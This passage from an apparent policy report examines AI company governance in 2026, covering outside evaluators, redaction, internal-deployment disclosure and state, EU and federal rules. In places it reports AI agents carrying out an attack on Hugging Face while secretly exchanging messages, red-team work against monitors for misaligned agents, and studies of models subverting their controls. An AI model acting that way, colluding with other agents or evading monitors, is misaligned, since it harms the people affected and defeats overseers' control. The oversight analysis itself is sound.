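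Wider access involves the hardest trade-off, because it reduces the risk that a few executives misuse a model but increases the risk that outsiders do. The report recommends different rules for different capabilities. It would share tools for strategy and general analysis widely, since one person's monopoly on them is probably worse than the harm from publishing them. Hacking tools would go first to people who defend important systems, with several parties monitoring their use. Employees and auditors would get the models that are best at AI research, so that they could examine anything an executive built. Military capabilities would stay restricted, with oversight from several public bodies. These distinctions are sensible, but one model may have all four capabilities, and a company can't always release one without the others.

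A company's own staff are also likely to disagree over access. Security engineers usually want fewer people to have the strongest models, while anyone worried about a coup wants more people to have them. Both can be right, and requiring several people to approve each sensitive use would partly satisfy both. It would also slow everyone down, and researchers on a deadline will ask for exceptions.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, because some people would take power if they had an easy opportunity but would not work for years to create one. Leaders also have a reason to agree to limits now, since most of them would lose if somebody else seized power. But an executive who believes a rival might do so may instead conclude that he should seize it first, or that his own allies should run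 the safeguards.

The protections that last longest will probably be those that a company's leaders cannot change alone. One example is a contract between a government and a developer on how military AI may behave, because both sides must agree to any change, whereas OpenAI can change its *Preparedness Framework* by itself. Davidson favours such contracts and would like people to start drafting them. The contracts would still offer little protection if the head of state and the chief executive were working together.

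## Outside evaluators, disclosure laws and audits

A chief executive can reassign a safety team, but not a regulator or a researcher paid by someone else. Outside checks are therefore harder for a company's leaders to remove than internal rules. The value of these checks depends on what the outsiders can see, whom they answer to and what they can do if the developer disagrees with them.

### METR's access at Anthropic

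For years, developers have invited outside researchers to test what a model can do and to look for flaws the company missed. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR access to its internal systems. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

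The exclusion of architecture matters because some of the most disputed safety decisions of 2026 were about architecture. METR's team could measure how much of a new model's reasoning people can read. If that amount fell, the team might be unable to tell whether Anthropic had chosen a design that makes less of the reasoning readable.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic withheld. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. This is true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can still remove much of the evidence for them.

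METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access and free tokens to run their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donors fund METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic therefore pays no fee that it could withhold, but it could take back the laptops and badges it provided.

METR's terms are the most generous of three levels that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report,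 and Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards.

Anthropic did not offer these terms from the start. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals for outside reviews, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of the limits on access.

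### What redaction looks like in practice

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how a right to redact works. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But it used similar access and raised the same problem. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

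METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators were very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. They wrote that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They were allowed to disclose the redactions, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

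Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the company was right to make them. Anthropic's argument is plausible, since a description of what doubled one company's speed would be very useful to its competitors. But the same argument could justify withholding nearly anything interesting about AI research. The redactions also mean that readers must take METR's word for a conclusion that METR itself considers uncertain.

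The study still told the public something that Anthropic had not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence wasn't false, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to two.

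METR has also openly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and cited its own research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later.

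### OpenAI's narrower pilots

In OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking the company's internal system for detecting misaligned agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and also found several. This kind of test gives engineers clear results to act on, but it doesn't show whether managers heed the system's warnings.

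On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and then probably test the company's monitors again. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, would help monitor and debug training.

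Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI agreed to give them relevant code, training data and reasoning traces, and to let them question unfinished versions of its models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because a finding might embarrass it.

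Apollo's access to employees is much more restricted. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

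Apollo is also limited in how it can use what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells the team that a manager saw a serious alert and let the run continue. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The evaluators might find the alert in a log, but the log probably won't show what the manager understood or why he let the run continue. The restriction therefore hinders a study of the people in charge of models much more than a study of the models themselves.

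In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, because the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

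OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Six people may learn more in four months by studying one well-defined question than by looking into a large company without one. But OpenAI and the evaluators set the scope before anyone knows where the problem is, and a team assigned to study one training run has little reason to ask why another team lost half its staff.

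### The Hugging Face inquiry as a test

The Hugging Face attack gave outside investigators a real failure to examine. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, METR published its views on which questions such an inquiry should answer, what access investigators would need and how they should share the results. METR published its own report on 26 August, so its investigators had at most about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. METR called the inquiry "brief" in the report's title.

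The inquiry covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, and it worked well on these questions. A company investigating its own model has reasons to prefer a flattering explanation, but the people who read the extensive logs in this inquiry had no stake in the model.

METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the facts most relevant to authority inside the company, such as the advice of 27 June, came from OpenAI's own report. If OpenAI had left them out, METR would have had no reason to include them under its agreed scope.

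Outside bodies without access to OpenAI had to rely on what others disclosed. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a brief in which a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. The panel could not question the company's managers or require changes to reporting lines.

Investigators can also take a disagreement to legislators. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident. A senator can ask a chief executive questions that METR's agreement did not cover, and Congress, unlike an evaluator, can compel an answer.

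### Why rules about releases miss internal use

Like OpenAI's 2025 framework, a law that applied mainly to releases would have been poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this problem to ordinary product law. Regulators usually assume that a company finishes a product before selling it, and that the danger begins with the sale. But an AI company can use an unfinished model to work on its own code months before any customer sees the model.

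The internal version may also be more dangerous than the one customers get, because it has fewer safety restrictions and may have permission to change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Outsiders learn about a released model from its users, researchers and the press, but they get none of this evidence about a model used only inside the company.

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in American and European rules as of January 2026. The rules are often unclear about which internal uses they cover. They also tend to require assessments at set moments, but a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools every week. Finally, regulators see mainly what companies choose or are obliged to tell them, so they may not know which model to ask about. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring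 data.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let federal regulators demand a model's code, training data and weights, which is more than METR gets at Anthropic. But its enforcement provisions would apply only once a company releases the model externally, so they would not cover a model used only inside the company.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for developers to answer about any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining its core systems, even if customers can use the same model. If models available to customers were exempt, a developer could avoid the questions by selling a version of its main research model.

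The table lists those of their proposed disclosures that could reveal a shift of power. The second column is an interpretation added here.

| Disclosure | What a change in the answer might reveal |
|---|---|
| Roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and whether there are levels of access | A few executives keeping the strongest model to themselves |
| The share of changes to frontier training that a human expert reviews, and how | Fewer people in a position to notice a hidden loyalty |
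| How long models usually work without human steering | Employees losing the chance to refuse or object |
| Which uses the company prohibits | Leaders dropping an inconvenient ban, such as one on models altering their own weights |
| Which worrying behaviour the company monitors, and how it plans to respond | Monitoring that no longer leads to any action |
| How the company reviews and updates its practices | Regular reviews becoming rare, or internal audits stopping |

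The first disclosure would be the most useful for this purpose. Suppose a company reports in March that 600 employees can use its best internal model, and in June that only 15 can, all of them senior managers. The change may have a good security reason, but a regulator would know to ask who approved it and what the 15 are doing with the model.

The paper's list has no question about who approves access or who can grant an exception, so a developer could answer every question without naming a decision-maker. It also leaves out how many people work on safety and whom they report to. Questions on both subjects would be simple to add, and answering them would take less work than reporting the scores on difficult research tests that the paper also requests.

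Disclosure has risks. A report on how a company uses its models may reveal a new method to competitors, and a description of its monitoring may help a hostile person, or a misaligned model, to evade it. News that a rival has moved much of its compute to automated research could also speed up a race. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This would prevent most of the leaks, but the public would then depend on the recipients to read the details and act on them.

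### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper note that the duties depend on words such as "extensively" that neither law defines. The European Union's code of practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the Act binds everyone who sells such a model in the EU.

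President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its text gives nobody a legal right to enforce it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
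| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Internal governance | A published framework, reviewed yearly by the company | Much the same, plus registration with the state | Clear responsibilities for risk, with enough staff and compute | Internal controls and a board committee |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | An external auditor or evaluator |
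| Internal use | Quarterly confidential summaries | Quarterly confidential summaries | A description of past and expected use in the model report | Depends on what each company shows its auditor |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Throughout the model's life | No legal deadline |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

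The American fines are small for these companies. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest of them. The threat of a public case may worry them more. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model in the EU market or withdraw it, a power most outsiders lack. Such an order could stop European sales, but not necessarily the model's use in an office in San Francisco.

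None of these rules directly prohibits a company from closing its safety team. Suppose a developer moves all its catastrophic-risk evaluators to product work and leaves its framework unchanged. If the framework promised tests by a named team, SB 53 would require the company to keep that promise or publish a change with reasons. If it promised only "appropriate testing", the remaining staff could run fewer tests and report the results on time. The state would see a summary without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides an independent way to verify it.

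The European code would be more likely to reveal the change, because the allocation of people, money and compute is part of the commitment. A regulator could reasonably ask who had taken over the evaluators' work and how much compute they now had. But somebody would first have to notice the change. Kwon and Casper say the European rules let developers judge when a change is material enough to require a new assessment.

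An auditor under the White House accord might notice that a lab had closed a safety team if the audit included staffing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both presented their outside evaluators as part of meeting the accord, but the two programmes give very different access. If both arrangements meet the accord, its minimum standard is low. METR's team at Anthropic would probably notice a closed safety team fastest, because the people it worked with would stop coming to meetings.

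Incident deadlines have a related weakness, because a company can report only the incidents it recognises. The staff who saw OpenAI's agents exchanging messages in May did not understand what they were seeing, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. An outside evaluator might have helped if the company had let one read the same messages.

Prosecutors can demand more than either state law routinely requires companies to report. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney general Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over messages and can make its managers testify, and Musk's case revealed the Safety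 and Security Committee's two requests for delay in this way. But lawsuits are slow and begin after the harm has occurred.

### Dependence and leaks

Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard. It less clearly meets the operational part, because it needs companies' permission to study their unreleased models, and a company that dislikes one report can decline the next. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, which gives organisations that hope to be chosen some reason to please them.

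METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment carried out with several developers, shows signs of this pressure. METR wrote that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR disclosed these limits and called for clearer standards on what companies should show the assessor and the public.

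Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator that works with several competitors holds secrets from all of them and is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

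METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. METR (2026) explained in February that, at the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they use codenames. These precautions make developers more willing to share information, but outsiders, and even some METR staff, may not know that an evaluation is under way, so they would not notice if a company ended it early.

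A contract could deal with part of this problem by requiring either side to announce promptly when access ends or shrinks. The announcement need not reveal any technical information, and it would make withdrawing access embarrassing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose going further. Companies would first publish who holds each power, then sign contracts that give an outside supervisor the authority to stop a system, and legislators would later make these arrangements binding. Banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks. Until a developer signs such a contract, an evaluator who finds a serious danger can only ask the company to stop, and may have to spend days negotiating what to publish.

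### What each check can see and do

The table covers the main arrangements as they stood in late 2026. The New York row describes powers that begin in January 2027.

| Check | What it can see | Whom it answers to | What it can do if the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most systems open to risk staff, but not architecture, customer data or privileged legal material | Its own leadership and donors | Publish its conclusions and publicly question redactions |
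| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Its own leadership | Object, but it needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, data, periods and employees | Its own leadership | Publish its conclusions and explain what it could not establish |
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry | Extensive logs of the agents' activity | Its own leadership and donors | Publish, subject to redaction, and testify to legislators |
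| California, under SB 53 | Published frameworks, confidential summaries and incident reports | The state's voters and courts | Seek fines in court |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a register of developers | The state's voters and courts | Seek fines in court |
| European Commission | Frameworks, model reports and whatever else it formally requests | EU governments, parliament and courts | Fine the developer or restrict the model's sale in the EU |
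| Auditor under the White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | Mainly the company that appoints it | Report its objections, with no legal power to enforce them |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Documents and testimony that the court orders | The state's voters and the court | Ask a judge to order changes or penalties |
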